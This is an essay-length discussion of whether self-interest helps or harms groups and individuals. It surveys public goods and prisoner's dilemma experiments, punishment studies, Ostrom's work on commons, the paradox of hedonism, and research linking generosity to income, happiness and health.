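Altruists may also do harm because they don't know who else is an altruist. Mohanty and Roy (2024), in *Individual versus group morality*, discuss an example by the economist Kaushik Basu in which two powerful people make choices that affect a powerless bystander. The bystander gets 4 if neither cares about him and 8 if both do. If only one does, he gets 2 or 4, depending on which one it is. When the powerful people are paired at random from a large population, his average falls slightly, from 4 to about 3.8, as the share who care grows from zero to one in six. The average then rises, passing 4 again when the share reaches one in three. Mohanty and Roy show that not knowing each other's motives can cause such a fall even in situations where more caring would never hurt the bystander if people did know. This happens only when caring people become so eager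 to help that they take risks on an unknown partner that the bystander himself would refuse.

Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, studies the same uncertainty in the prisoner's dilemma. Each player values the other's payoff at some fraction of her own and knows only her own fraction. If we apply this to Andy and Betty, what Andy should do depends on *q*, the probability he assigns to Betty staying silent. Staying silent will cost him 3 − 2*q* years of freedom on average and give her 7 + 2*q*, so he will do it if he values her freedom at least (3 − 2*q*)/(7 + 2*q*) as much as his own. As *q* rises from 0 to 1, this fraction falls from 3/7 to 1/9, the same two thresholds as before.

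Now suppose that prisoners differ in their concern for others, with levels spread evenly between those thresholds. They will all confess if they expect confessions and all stay silent if they expect silence, so two groups with the same concern for others could behave in opposite ways. Hashidate proves that this can happen when players would lose more by cooperating with a partner who cheats than they would gain by cheating a partner who cooperates, as Andy and Betty would. When the gain is larger than the loss, there is only one symmetric equilibrium.

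Hashidate also finds that doubt can destroy cooperation. In one example, with different payoffs, a player's best estimate is a 64% chance that her partner cares enough to cooperate. If she distrusts her estimate and guards against being wrong, she may act as if the chance were only 36%. She needs better information about her partner, and Hashidate suggests that a shared history or a conversation beforehand might be enough to get people to cooperate.

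## What group experiments show about self-interest and collective outcomes

Whether a group cooperates depends on how much its members care about one another and on what each expects the others to do. Economists can't work out from theory how much real people care about and trust one another, so they observe groups playing games for money, most often the public goods game.

### Four people with 20 tokens each

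In the usual version, four strangers sit at computers and never learn who the others are. Each gets 20 tokens, worth cash at the end, and decides how many to put into a common fund. Every token in the fund pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whether or not they contributed.

| What the players do | Each giver ends with | Each non-giver ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give 20 | 32 | – | 128 |
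| Three give 20, one gives nothing | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| Nobody gives | – | 20 | 80 |

Each token a player puts in the fund costs her 0.6 overall and brings the other three players 1.2 between them. A player who cares only about her own money therefore gives nothing. Someone who valued the others' earnings at more than half her own would give everything, and someone who valued them at less than half would give nothing. Since neither the cost nor the benefit of a token depends on how much the others give, a player with a fixed level of concern shouldn't adjust her gift to theirs.

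Most players fit neither prediction. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, pooled 237 such games with 17,940 participants. People gave 49% of their tokens on average in the first round, and the average fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. If four players all gave 49%, they would each end with about 26 tokens, roughly halfway between the selfish outcome and the best one.

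### Giving if others give

In 2001 Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr found a way to measure how people's giving changes with what others give. Each player fills in a table showing how many tokens she will give for each average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. The experimenters then use one player's table to set her actual contribution, so an insincere answer can cost her money. Because she answers for every case, her answers don't depend on her guess about how generous the others are.

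Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, combined 17 replications with more than 7,000 contribution tables. The most common pattern was conditional cooperation, which means giving more when others give more. Many people gave nothing in every case, and very few gave the same positive amount regardless of what others gave. In one experiment with 96 people, *The signaling role of feedback in the repeated public goods game*, 53% were conditional cooperators, 21% were free riders and 26% were neither. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, put only a quarter of their participants in a distinct group of "strong" conditional cooperators.

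A few free riders in such a mixture could explain why giving declines. Suppose three players each give whatever the other three gave on average in the previous round, and the fourth never gives. If the three start at 10 tokens, they each give 6⅔ in the second round, about 4½ in the third, and little more than 1 by the sixth. Without the fourth player, they would keep giving 10. Giving in real groups declines much more slowly, so real conditional cooperators either reduce their giving more gradually than this or are fewer.

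Conditional cooperators might dislike earning less than free riders, or they might be following a norm of doing one's share. Suchon and Théroude (2025), in *Cooperation across the inequality divide*, tested these explanations with data from 24 studies in which some players started with more tokens than others. The rich gave a smaller share of their tokens than the poor, and the gap grew as the starting amounts became more unequal. If people wanted equal earnings, the rich should have given a larger share. Suchon and Théroude think people try to match the share that others give, but that the rich hold back because giving the same share means giving up more tokens.

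### Whether the players understand the game

Burton-Chellew and West doubt that either motive explains much. They think many players want money but don't understand the game, and give less once they notice that giving lowers their earnings. In the standard game, a player's own choice can change her earnings by at most 12 tokens, while the others' choices can change them by 24, so she may give more and still see her earnings rise. In smaller groups, or where each token given returns less, her own choice matters more and she should learn faster. Across the 237 games, giving did fall faster where players had more influence over their own earnings.

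Burton-Chellew and West also ran the game as a "black box", in which players put money in and saw a payoff without knowing that other people were involved. These players could hardly have been acting out of generosity, yet in groups of three with the same return of 0.4, their contributions started at 46% and ended 16 rounds later at 15%. Burton-Chellew and West also looked at ten games in which a contributor gets back more than she puts in, so giving everything is best for everybody. People gave only 66% at first, which neither selfishness nor generosity explains.

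*The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) applies the same idea to the tables. In this experiment, 845 people filled in one table for a game with three other people and another for a game with three computers that gave at random. Players gave the computers 89% as much as they gave people, even though nobody benefits from a gift to a computer. By the usual definition, 76% were conditional cooperators with people and 69% with computers. Only 7% gave conditionally to people and nothing to computers, as someone who cared about fairness and understood the game would, and only 9% gave nothing to either, as an egoist who understood it would.

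The number of fair-minded people in the tables is therefore too high, and an egoist can argue that some of the givers were trying to serve themselves and made mistakes. If so, these groups earn more than four competent egoists would partly because of those mistakes, and they lose that advantage as their members learn. But confusion can't fully explain unselfish behaviour, because someone dividing $10 with a stranger in a dictator game has nothing to misunderstand, and neither does a clerk who finds a wallet. Some people may also cooperate with machines out of a habit formed with other people, rather than because they misread the instructions.

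### Paying to punish free riders

Players behave very differently if they can punish one another. After each round they see what everyone gave, and each can pay 1 token to take 3 away from another player. Many people do this, even though a self-interested player would have no reason to in the last round and would prefer to leave it to someone else in earlier rounds.

Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Here are average gifts, out of 20 tokens, in some of those cities:

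| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment clearly or probably raised giving in 11 cities and made no reliable difference in the other five. In some cities, people punished those who had given as much as they had, or more, about as harshly as they punished free riders. The more a city's students punished these cooperators, the less they gave. Revenge seems to partly explain why they did it, since people who were punished in one round punished more cooperators in the next. Herrmann and colleagues found more punishment of cooperators in countries with a weak rule of law, and in countries whose citizens are more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. Students don't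 represent a whole population, and 16 places are few for comparing countries, but Balliet and Van Lange pooled 83 studies with 7,361 people and similarly found that punishment did more for cooperation in societies where people trust one another.

Groups that give more don't necessarily earn more. Punishing someone by one step destroys 4 tokens, counting the punisher's cost, while each extra token in the fund adds only 0.6 to the group's total. The group needs nearly seven extra tokens in the fund to recover the cost of one step, and in short experiments it often doesn't get them. Yong (2008), in *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, reports a study by Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton in which 207 people played in groups of three. Over ten rounds, players who could punish earned 4.7 tokens a round less than players who couldn't. Over fifty rounds they earned about 3 more, because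 once people expected punishment they cooperated, and players rarely had to punish.

That gain may depend on punishers being safe from retaliation. Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2012), in *In the long-run we are all dead*, had 120 students play the four-person game for 30 rounds. In the last 15 rounds, players earned 22.7 tokens a round with no punishment and 27.7 when they could punish anonymously. When players could see who had punished them and retaliate, they earned 24.3, too close to 22.7 to count as an improvement. They contributed nearly as much as players who could punish anonymously, but feuds used up about 3 tokens per person per round. Ambrus and Greiner (2011) found that ordinary punishment lowered earnings even in the long run when players couldn't observe contributions accurately, as is usual outside a laboratory.

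Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough attempt to sort out these results, in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*. They recruited 7,100 people online and varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, number of rounds and whether players could chat. Punishment raised average giving from 73% to 80% but lowered the groups' efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63. On this scale, 0 is what groups earn if nobody gives and 1 is what they earn if everybody gives everything. A second wave of games, with more groups in each setting, showed a smaller fall, from 0.72 to 0.68, which could just about be chance. The effect varied widely between settings. In the second wave, punishment cut efficiency by 44% in one setting and raised it by 29% in another.

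Whether players could chat was more than three times as useful as any other feature for predicting how well groups did with punishment. Longer games helped only where players could chat, which fits poorly with Engelmann and Nikiforakis, whose anonymous punishers gained over 30 rounds without chat. How much damage a punisher could do for her money made almost no difference. Alsobay and colleagues also asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to predict the results. The academics did no better than the public, and nobody beat a simple statistical model. This is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions about how societies work from one experiment.

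*Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024), the largest meta-analysis, covers six decades of experiments with 229,528 participants. In line with other research, its results show that communication, rewards and punishments raise cooperation most. It measures cooperation but not what groups have left after paying for punishment.

These experiments show how punishment affects giving more clearly than they show why people give. A free rider who starts contributing after losing 9 tokens may be as selfish as before. Punishers are harder for psychological egoism to explain, because they pay to discipline people they will never knowingly meet. They may be angry on behalf of the other group members, enforcing a norm, or simply enjoying it. In Athens and Riyadh, some punishers were probably taking revenge, so acting against one's material interest doesn't necessarily benefit anyone.

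### Quick decisions and slow ones

In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak claimed that people are generous by instinct and selfish on reflection. In their experiments, players who had to decide within ten seconds gave more to the fund than players who had to wait. They argued that cooperation usually benefits people in daily life, where they meet again, so it becomes a habit. Only someone who stops to think notices that it doesn't benefit them in an anonymous game. If that were right, self-interested reasoning would itself damage groups.

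The claim that time pressure makes people more cooperative has not held up well. *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* (Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester, 2014) tested how general the effect was. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) lists it among the studies that found no effect, and also lists studies in which time pressure raised or lowered cooperation. In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated one of the original experiments to an agreed plan. Players under time pressure gave 0.4 percentage points less than the others, whereas in the original data they gave 8.6 points more. When the replication counted only people who obeyed the time limits, as the original analysis had done, hurried players gave about 10 points more. But two-thirds of the hurried players had missed the deadline. Excluding them compares people who happen to be fast with nearly everybody in the other group, and fast people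 may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they read the instructions.

*Is intuition really cooperative?* reports that 12 of the 27 time-limit studies in an earlier meta-analysis by Rand came from researchers unconnected with the original group, and that none of those 12 found more cooperation under time pressure. Its own experiment, which accounted for participants who missed the deadline, did find some. *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis* found none, and *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty* found an effect in the first rounds that then faded. In 2020, Amanda Kvarven and colleagues pooled 82 experiments with 29,315 participants, covering time pressure and other ways of discouraging thought. They found a small overall effect, but no detectable difference once they excluded six experiments that had told people to rely on their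 emotions. Such instructions may also hint at what the experimenter wants participants to do.

Thinking may change which unselfish motive people act on. Capraro, Corgnet and colleagues (2016), in *Deliberation favours social efficiency by making people disregard their relative shares*, asked people in the United States and India to make six choices about dividing money with a stranger. One group had to choose within 5 seconds and another had to wait at least 15. Those who waited were more likely to choose whatever made the total largest. Those who hurried paid more attention to who got more, so some equalised the amounts and others kept the stranger behind. The time limits did not significantly change how many people took the most for themselves, although waiting may have made this more common among the 100 people new to such experiments. People who scored well on a test of resisting tempting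 wrong answers also preferred larger totals, and slightly more of them may have been purely selfish.

The choices in these experiments mostly let people help someone else a lot while giving up very little, so the results are weaker evidence about serious sacrifices. Still, they don't support the idea that reasoning leads people to egoism.

### Economics students

Perhaps people cooperate less when they learn to reason from self-interest. Economics students spend years on models in which everyone is self-interested, and in 1981 Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames reported that economics graduate students put only about 20% of their money into a public fund. Other participants had put in 40% to 60%, but most of them were high-school students, so the groups differed in more than their field of study. In 1993 Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan compared undergraduates in a prisoner's dilemma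 played for money. About 60% of economics majors chose not to cooperate, compared with 39% of other students.

Comparing economics students with other students can't show whether economics makes people selfish or selfish people choose economics. One way to find out is to test students before they have learned much economics. John Carter and Michael Irons did this in 1991 with a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. Economics students kept more than others did, and the gap was already there among first-years.

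Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier used a better source, University of Zurich records that let them follow real gifts from enrolment onwards. Every semester the university asks each student whether they want to donate to two funds for students in need. Students who had chosen economics gave less from the start, and studying the subject didn't widen the gap. In 2011, Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose found the same for economics majors at the University of Washington, but students from other subjects gave less after taking an economics course.

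Other evidence suggests that teaching matters a little. Frank and his colleagues asked students at the beginning and end of a term whether they would return a lost envelope of money, and whether they expected others to. Students of an economist who specialised in game theory became more cynical than students taking astronomy. But Daniele Girardi and colleagues tested students before and after a microeconomics course in 2021 and found hardly any change in their generosity or in how generous they thought other people were.

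Most of the difference therefore seems to come from selection. If many people give to a public fund because they have misread the game, economics students may also give less because they understand it better. That can't explain the Zurich donations, where there was nothing to work out.

### When a fine becomes a price

Rules can also change how people see a situation. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where parents sometimes arrived late, so that a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks, six of the centres began to fine parents who were more than ten minutes late. The fine was 10 shekels per child, less than a babysitter cost for an hour. Lateness rose steadily to nearly twice its old level, though it should have fallen if parents had been weighing only costs and benefits. It stayed at that level after the centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later.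 There was no similar rise in the four centres that never had a fine.

The well-known explanation is that parents used to feel bad about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned her extra time into something they could buy. On this view, their concern for her had limited lateness, and a rule designed for self-interested people removed that concern. But Gneezy and Rustichini, who published the study in 2000, also offered an explanation that an egoist could accept. Before the fine, parents didn't know what the centre might do if they were often late, and it might have asked them to leave. They learned from the fine that the worst it would do was charge them 10 shekels. Both explanations fit the fact that lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, and the experiment doesn't show which is right.

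Incentives don't always backfire. Nicola Lacetera and colleagues studied thousands of American blood drives and found that small gifts brought in more donors, though some came from neighbouring drives that offered nothing. A bigger fine would presumably have worked in Haifa too. A penalty is most likely to backfire when it is too weak to change behaviour by itself but strong enough to replace people's existing reason to cooperate. Juan Camilo Cárdenas and colleagues saw this when villagers in rural Colombia played a game about gathering firewood from a shared forest. Some groups were given a rule about how much to gather, enforced by occasional inspections and a modest penalty. These villagers held back at first but then took more and more, and they ended up worse off than groups that had no rule but could talk to one another.

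### Meadows and fishing grounds

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying communities that manage a shared resource themselves. Theorists had often assumed that users of a common pasture or fishery would ruin it unless a government took control or someone owned it. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described many groups that had lasted without either, some for centuries.

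The Swiss village of Törbel has shared its high pastures under written rules for more than 500 years. A rule from 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows up in summer than he can feed through the winter. A local official fines people who break it and keeps half the money, which gives him a reason to enforce it. Fishermen at Alanya in Turkey used to fight over the best spots. Now they draw lots for starting places in September and each moves along one place every day, so everyone gets a turn at the good spots. The fisherman due a good spot that day has the strongest reason to watch for cheats, and he is already there to see them.

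Both arrangements would work fairly well among egoists, so they are useful evidence. The parties made the rules themselves, could see whether others followed them, and started with light penalties. Ostrom found these features, among others, in most of the successful cases and missing from many failures, such as overcrowded fisheries elsewhere on the Turkish coast. In 2010 Michael Cox and two colleagues checked her list against 91 later studies and found it well supported. But none of this comes from a controlled experiment. Communities that cooperate well may be the ones able to create such rules, and historians hear less about communities that tried them and collapsed.

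In 1992 Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner had groups draw on a shared resource under different rules. Groups that could talk once and then chose to adopt penalties kept about nine-tenths of the possible gains, after subtracting the cost of the penalties. Groups that couldn't talk and had penalties imposed on them wasted most of their gains. *An Evolutionary Perspective on the Long-Term Efficiency of Costly Punishment* uses field cases and evidence from hunter-gatherers to argue that groups with penalties do better in the long run, although short experiments suggest the opposite.

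Self-interest alone might not have produced these rules, because an egoist might leave it to someone else to call the first meeting or patrol the forest, just as she might leave others to campaign for a road toll. Suchon and Théroude cite several field studies in which people's behaviour in the public goods game predicted how they cooperated in real life. In one, Devesh Rustagi and colleagues visited 49 groups in Ethiopia that each manage a stretch of forest. Members played a cooperation game for money with an anonymous partner, and the researchers then counted trees. Groups with more conditional cooperators had healthier forests, partly because conditional cooperators spent more hours on patrol than free riders did. The study can't prove that the cooperators caused the healthy forests, since living beside a well-run forest may teach people to cooperate.

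## Whether self-interested people do better for themselves

A well-run forest benefits everyone who lives beside it, including people who never help patrol it. So even if groups of cooperators prosper, an egoist will ask whether she would do better by patrolling or by staying at home. Philosophers have long argued that people who aim only at their own happiness tend to miss it. More recently, social scientists have compared the incomes, families, moods and health of generous and selfish people.

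### Missing happiness by aiming at it

In *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, Butler argued that people do not do better for themselves as self-love takes over their minds. He thought happiness comes from getting particular things they want, such as food, honour or a friend's welfare. The wish to be happy can motivate a person to pursue these things, but the wish itself is not happiness. Someone who wanted only her own happiness could therefore not be happy at all. Milder self-absorption also does harm, because a person who constantly attends to her own interest worries needlessly and overlooks pleasures within reach.

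Butler also argued that concern for others is no more opposed to self-interest than ambition is. He suspected that people think otherwise because they confuse happiness with property. People who give money away have less of it, but many rich people could give a good deal without enjoying life any less. He thought a benevolent person has an advantage over an ambitious one when both fail, since she can be glad that she tried.

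Sidgwick thought Butler had overstated how far pleasure depends on earlier desire, because many pleasures, such as those of smell and hearing, come without it. But active pleasures do require a desire for something besides pleasure. Someone who sits down to a game usually doesn't care beforehand whether she wins. She wants the excitement of the contest, but she gets it only if she comes to want to win. Sidgwick called this difficulty, which hunters, scholars and artists also face, the "fundamental paradox of Hedonism". It gives an egoist a reason to want things besides her own happiness, but not much reason to choose her neighbour's welfare over a game she enjoys.

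Henry Sidgwick didn't think the paradox of hedonism refuted egoism. The paradox is that people who focus too much on their own pleasure get less of it. He called the egoist's method "practically self-limiting", meaning that a sensible egoist will put her own happiness out of mind for much of the time. He didn't think this was very difficult, since people constantly forget their original goals and start to value the means, often more than is good for them. Even a person who began by caring only about her own pleasure could usually become interested in something by working at it. Sidgwick describes a man who finds life dull and takes up some scientific or socially useful work just to have an occupation. The work is irksome at first, but after a while he wants it to succeed, and then he enjoys it.

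Kindness works in a similar way, except that it is harder to produce. Sidgwick took from the eighteenth-century philosopher Francis Hutcheson the idea that a person can cultivate affection for the sake of its pleasures, as a glutton cultivates an appetite, but can't summon it at will. Once she has it, she wants the other person's good for its own sake, even if her reason for cultivating it was selfish. Sidgwick thought an egoist must give up only the pleasure of complete self-renunciation, since she can't both want to secure her happiness and be willing to lose it. He considered that pleasure too rare to matter much.

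Parfit's example of Kate, a writer, is more awkward for the egoist. Kate's strongest desire is to write the best books she can. Because of this desire she loves her work, but she also works so hard that she collapses and is depressed for a while. If happiness is what is good for her, she acts against her interest each time she overworks. But to stop, she would have to care much less about her books, and then she would find the work boring, which would be worse for her. As with the man stranded in the desert, Parfit thought that this doesn't refute egoism, since under egoism Kate should keep the desire that makes her happiest on the whole.

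An egoist can therefore accept the paradox and plan around it. How much she should plan to care about other people, if at all, depends on how well people who care about others fare.

### Income, children and relationships

In 2020 Kimmo Eriksson of Stockholm University and three colleagues published the best-known study of whether self-interested people do better for themselves. They looked at income and number of children because economists and evolutionary theorists expect self-interest to increase both. Their data covered more than 60,000 people, according to Quartz's *Selfish people earn less money than generous people*.

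Pacific Standard's *Altruists Make More Money and Have More Kids* describes the four data sets. In a British survey that follows the same households over time, Eriksson and his colleagues scored people by how much they gave to charity and how much time they volunteered in 2010, then looked at their incomes and families in 2016. Generous people's incomes and number of children had risen more than selfish people's. An American survey that followed people for 14 years showed the same pattern, and the most generous quarter had the highest incomes and the most children. In the other two data sets, one American and one European, moderately generous people tended to earn the most.

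Few people would have predicted this. Beasley's *It (literally) pays to be generous* reports a separate survey in which 68% of people expected selfish people to earn more and only 9% expected them to earn less.

Hoyer, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2022), in *Greed*, then tested the idea on 2,367 Dutch adults. They measured selfishness with three questions about helping people in need, which Eriksson's team had used in its first study, and with six choices about dividing money with another person. They also measured greed, with statements such as "I always want more". The table gives the correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no link. Chance could easily produce correlations of 0.04 or less in a sample this size.

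| | Unwillingness to help | Keeping more for oneself | Greed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income | 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Household income | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.07 |
| Number of children | −0.08 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| Length of longest relationship | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.26 |
| Satisfaction with life | −0.03 | −0.07 | −0.14 |

In the Dutch data from Hoyer and her colleagues, people who were unwilling to help, on the measure taken from Eriksson's study, earned no less than anyone else but had fewer children. Adjusting for age and sex halved the link with children to 0.04, though it remained detectable. After the same adjustment, people who kept more of the money for themselves earned a little less. But when the researchers corrected for the imprecision of their questionnaires, this second group no longer had lower household incomes, and people who were unwilling to help had slightly higher ones.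 The data therefore give little support to the claim that generosity raises income.

Greedy people lived in slightly richer households but had fewer children and shorter relationships. Age probably explains part of this, because younger people are greedier and have had less time to have children or long relationships. Greedy people were also less satisfied with life, even after Hoyer and colleagues controlled for age.

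None of this quite tests egoism. Someone who always wants more and is never satisfied is a poor example of a person pursuing her own good over her whole life. A shrewd egoist might volunteer every weekend for her reputation, and would then count as generous in the British data. Income and children are also imperfect measures of how well a life goes, since a person who never wanted children is not worse off for having none.

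### Spending on others and doing kind things

Studies of happiness come closer to what an egoist wants to know. Aknin (2013) recounts that among more than 600 North Americans, those who spent more on gifts and charity were happier, even after allowing for income. Since happy people may just be more generous, in 2008 Elizabeth Dunn, Lara Aknin and Michael Norton gave 46 people $5 or $20 in the morning and assigned each of them to spend it on either themselves or someone else by the end of the day. Those who spent it on someone else were happier that evening, and the amount made no difference.

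Forty-six people is a small group, and in 2020 Aknin and four colleagues repeated the main types of experiment with much larger groups, committing in advance to how they would analyse the results. In the first, 712 students bought something either for themselves or for a stranger in need, and those who bought for the stranger were happier just afterwards. In the second, 1,950 adults remembered a time when they had spent money on themselves or on someone else, and there was no difference in happiness. The researchers suspected that people hadn't engaged with the task, so they changed it slightly, ran it again with 5,199 people, and found a small difference. The effect seems to be real, and stronger when people spend the money than when they remember spending it.

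Oliver Curry and colleagues (2018) pooled 27 experiments on kind acts, with about 4,000 participants. Kindness raised the giver's well-being by 0.28 standard deviations on average, so a randomly chosen person who had been kind would be happier than a randomly chosen person from a comparison group about 58% of the time. Bryant Hui and colleagues (2020) pooled studies of nearly 200,000 people, including many surveys, and found a correlation of 0.13 between helping and well-being. With a correlation of that size, roughly 54% of the more helpful half of the population would be in the happier half, compared with 46% of the less helpful half.

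These benefits are modest, and most experiments measured them within minutes or weeks. When Ashley Whillans and colleagues randomly assigned students to volunteer in the community for 10 to 12 weeks, the volunteers' well-being rose no more than other students' did. An egoist who volunteers to become happier might therefore be disappointed.

### Helping and health

Volunteers also live longer. In a 2013 meta-analysis, older people who volunteered were 47% less likely to die during the studies than those who didn't, but the figure fell to 24% after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the two groups. Some of the remaining gap may also be due to differences in health, because people need to be fairly healthy to volunteer and no survey measures everything about their health.

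Experiments avoid this problem, but they are shorter and can't measure deaths. Byrne, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial Interventions and Health Outcomes*, reviewed 30 studies that compared people who were encouraged to help others with people who weren't. Of the 22 that measured the givers' own health, 17 found an improvement, five found no significant difference, and none found harm. These counts can mislead, because researchers are more likely to publish positive results. When Byrne and colleagues combined results from studies that measured the same thing, such as anxiety or depressive symptoms, they found no reliable difference. But they could combine only two or three studies for each symptom, so they might have missed a small benefit.

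### Helping by choice and helping from duty

In earlier experiments, adults became happier when they chose freely to help than when someone else controlled whether they helped. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Motivation Counts*, looked for the same difference in 139 children aged three and five in Beijing. Each child finished half of a puzzle and received six stickers, which she could share in private with an absent child. The stickers belonged to both children if the absent child had done the other half of the puzzle, and only to the child in the room if an adult had done it.

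Children gave away more stickers when they owed them, 1.8 on average compared with 1.0 when they didn't. But they looked happier sharing stickers than keeping them only when they owed nothing. Raters who didn't know what the study was about scored the children's faces on a seven-point scale. Children who shared without owing averaged 4.27 while putting stickers in the other child's envelope and 4.06 while putting them in their own. Those who owed averaged 4.09 and 4.16, a difference that could easily be chance.

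The gap is about a fifth of a point. The children in both versions were free to keep everything, so the experiment compares giving a gift with giving what is owed more than it compares free with forced giving. If adults are similar, this weakens the case that acting morally makes people better off, because much of common-sense morality consists of obligations, such as keeping promises and returning what one has borrowed, and the pleasure of giving may be weakest in those cases.

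### Whether generosity is the cause

Success may lead to generosity rather than result from it. In the British data, people counted as generous partly because of how much money they gave, and richer people can give more. *The Link Between Income, Income Inequality, and Prosocial Behavior Around the World* covers 948,837 people in 133 countries, and those with high incomes were more likely to donate in every version of the analysis. Other evidence is mixed. *Higher income individuals are more generous when local economic inequality is high* (Suss, 2023) describes some experiments in which people of higher social class gave less or behaved less ethically, and others in which better-off people were more likely to return misdelivered letters.

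A large meta-analysis found that people of higher social class help slightly more, according to PsyPost's *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial according to large meta-analysis*. The correlation was 0.065 when others could see them and only 0.016 in private, so the rich may care about looking generous. Both correlations are tiny and might explain only tiny differences in income.

Eriksson's team measured generosity first and the rise in income afterwards, which rules out the later money causing the earlier giving, but not a common cause of both. For example, a newly qualified doctor may already give more than her neighbours and be about to earn much more, without her generosity affecting her income. Eriksson thinks that unselfish people build better relationships, which help them find work and partners, but he told PsyPost (*Study finds selfish people have fewer children and earn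 less money*) that he could not test this with his data.

Even if the link is causal, more generosity may not mean more money. The top earners in two of Eriksson's data sets were only moderately generous. Beasley suggests very generous people may choose poorly paid work, such as teaching or caring for others. If so, they have given up some income for a job they value, and may be no worse off.

Averages can also hide people who do badly. The organisational psychologist Adam Grant, in *Give and Take* (2013), found that both the worst and the best performers among engineers, medical students and salespeople were often those who helped others most. According to Quartz, the successful ones were generous without sacrificing themselves. Those at the bottom presumably let colleagues use up their time. If a company has as many exploited givers as thriving ones, its givers may earn the same on average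 as everyone else, even though hardly any of them earns close to that average. Surveys of life satisfaction also leave out the people who lose most, such as a soldier who dies smothering a grenade.

### What an egoist should do about it

The evidence gives an egoist some reason to care about other people, though it is stronger for gains in happiness than in income. She could probably get any career benefit just by acting helpfully, but if Hutcheson was right, she gets the pleasure of helping only if she wants the other person to do well.

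She would also have reason to care selectively. Wu and colleagues note that adults in one study were happier after spending money on close friends and family than on people they knew less well. So for her own happiness, she would give mostly to people she already loves, who may need it least, and she would have reason to stop before colleagues began to exploit her. She might help the stranger in the canal as a side effect of becoming the sort of person who can't watch someone drown. But the results are averages, and mostly small ones, so they can't show that every kind act benefits the person who does it, and they don't cover large sacrifices.

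If the results were much stronger and concern for others always benefited the person who felt it, ethical egoism would require everyone to cultivate that concern, and would match common-sense morality far more often than critics expect. Egoists would have an excellent reason to care about other people, but that wouldn't answer Prichard and Ewing, who denied that the benefit to the kind person is what makes kindness right.
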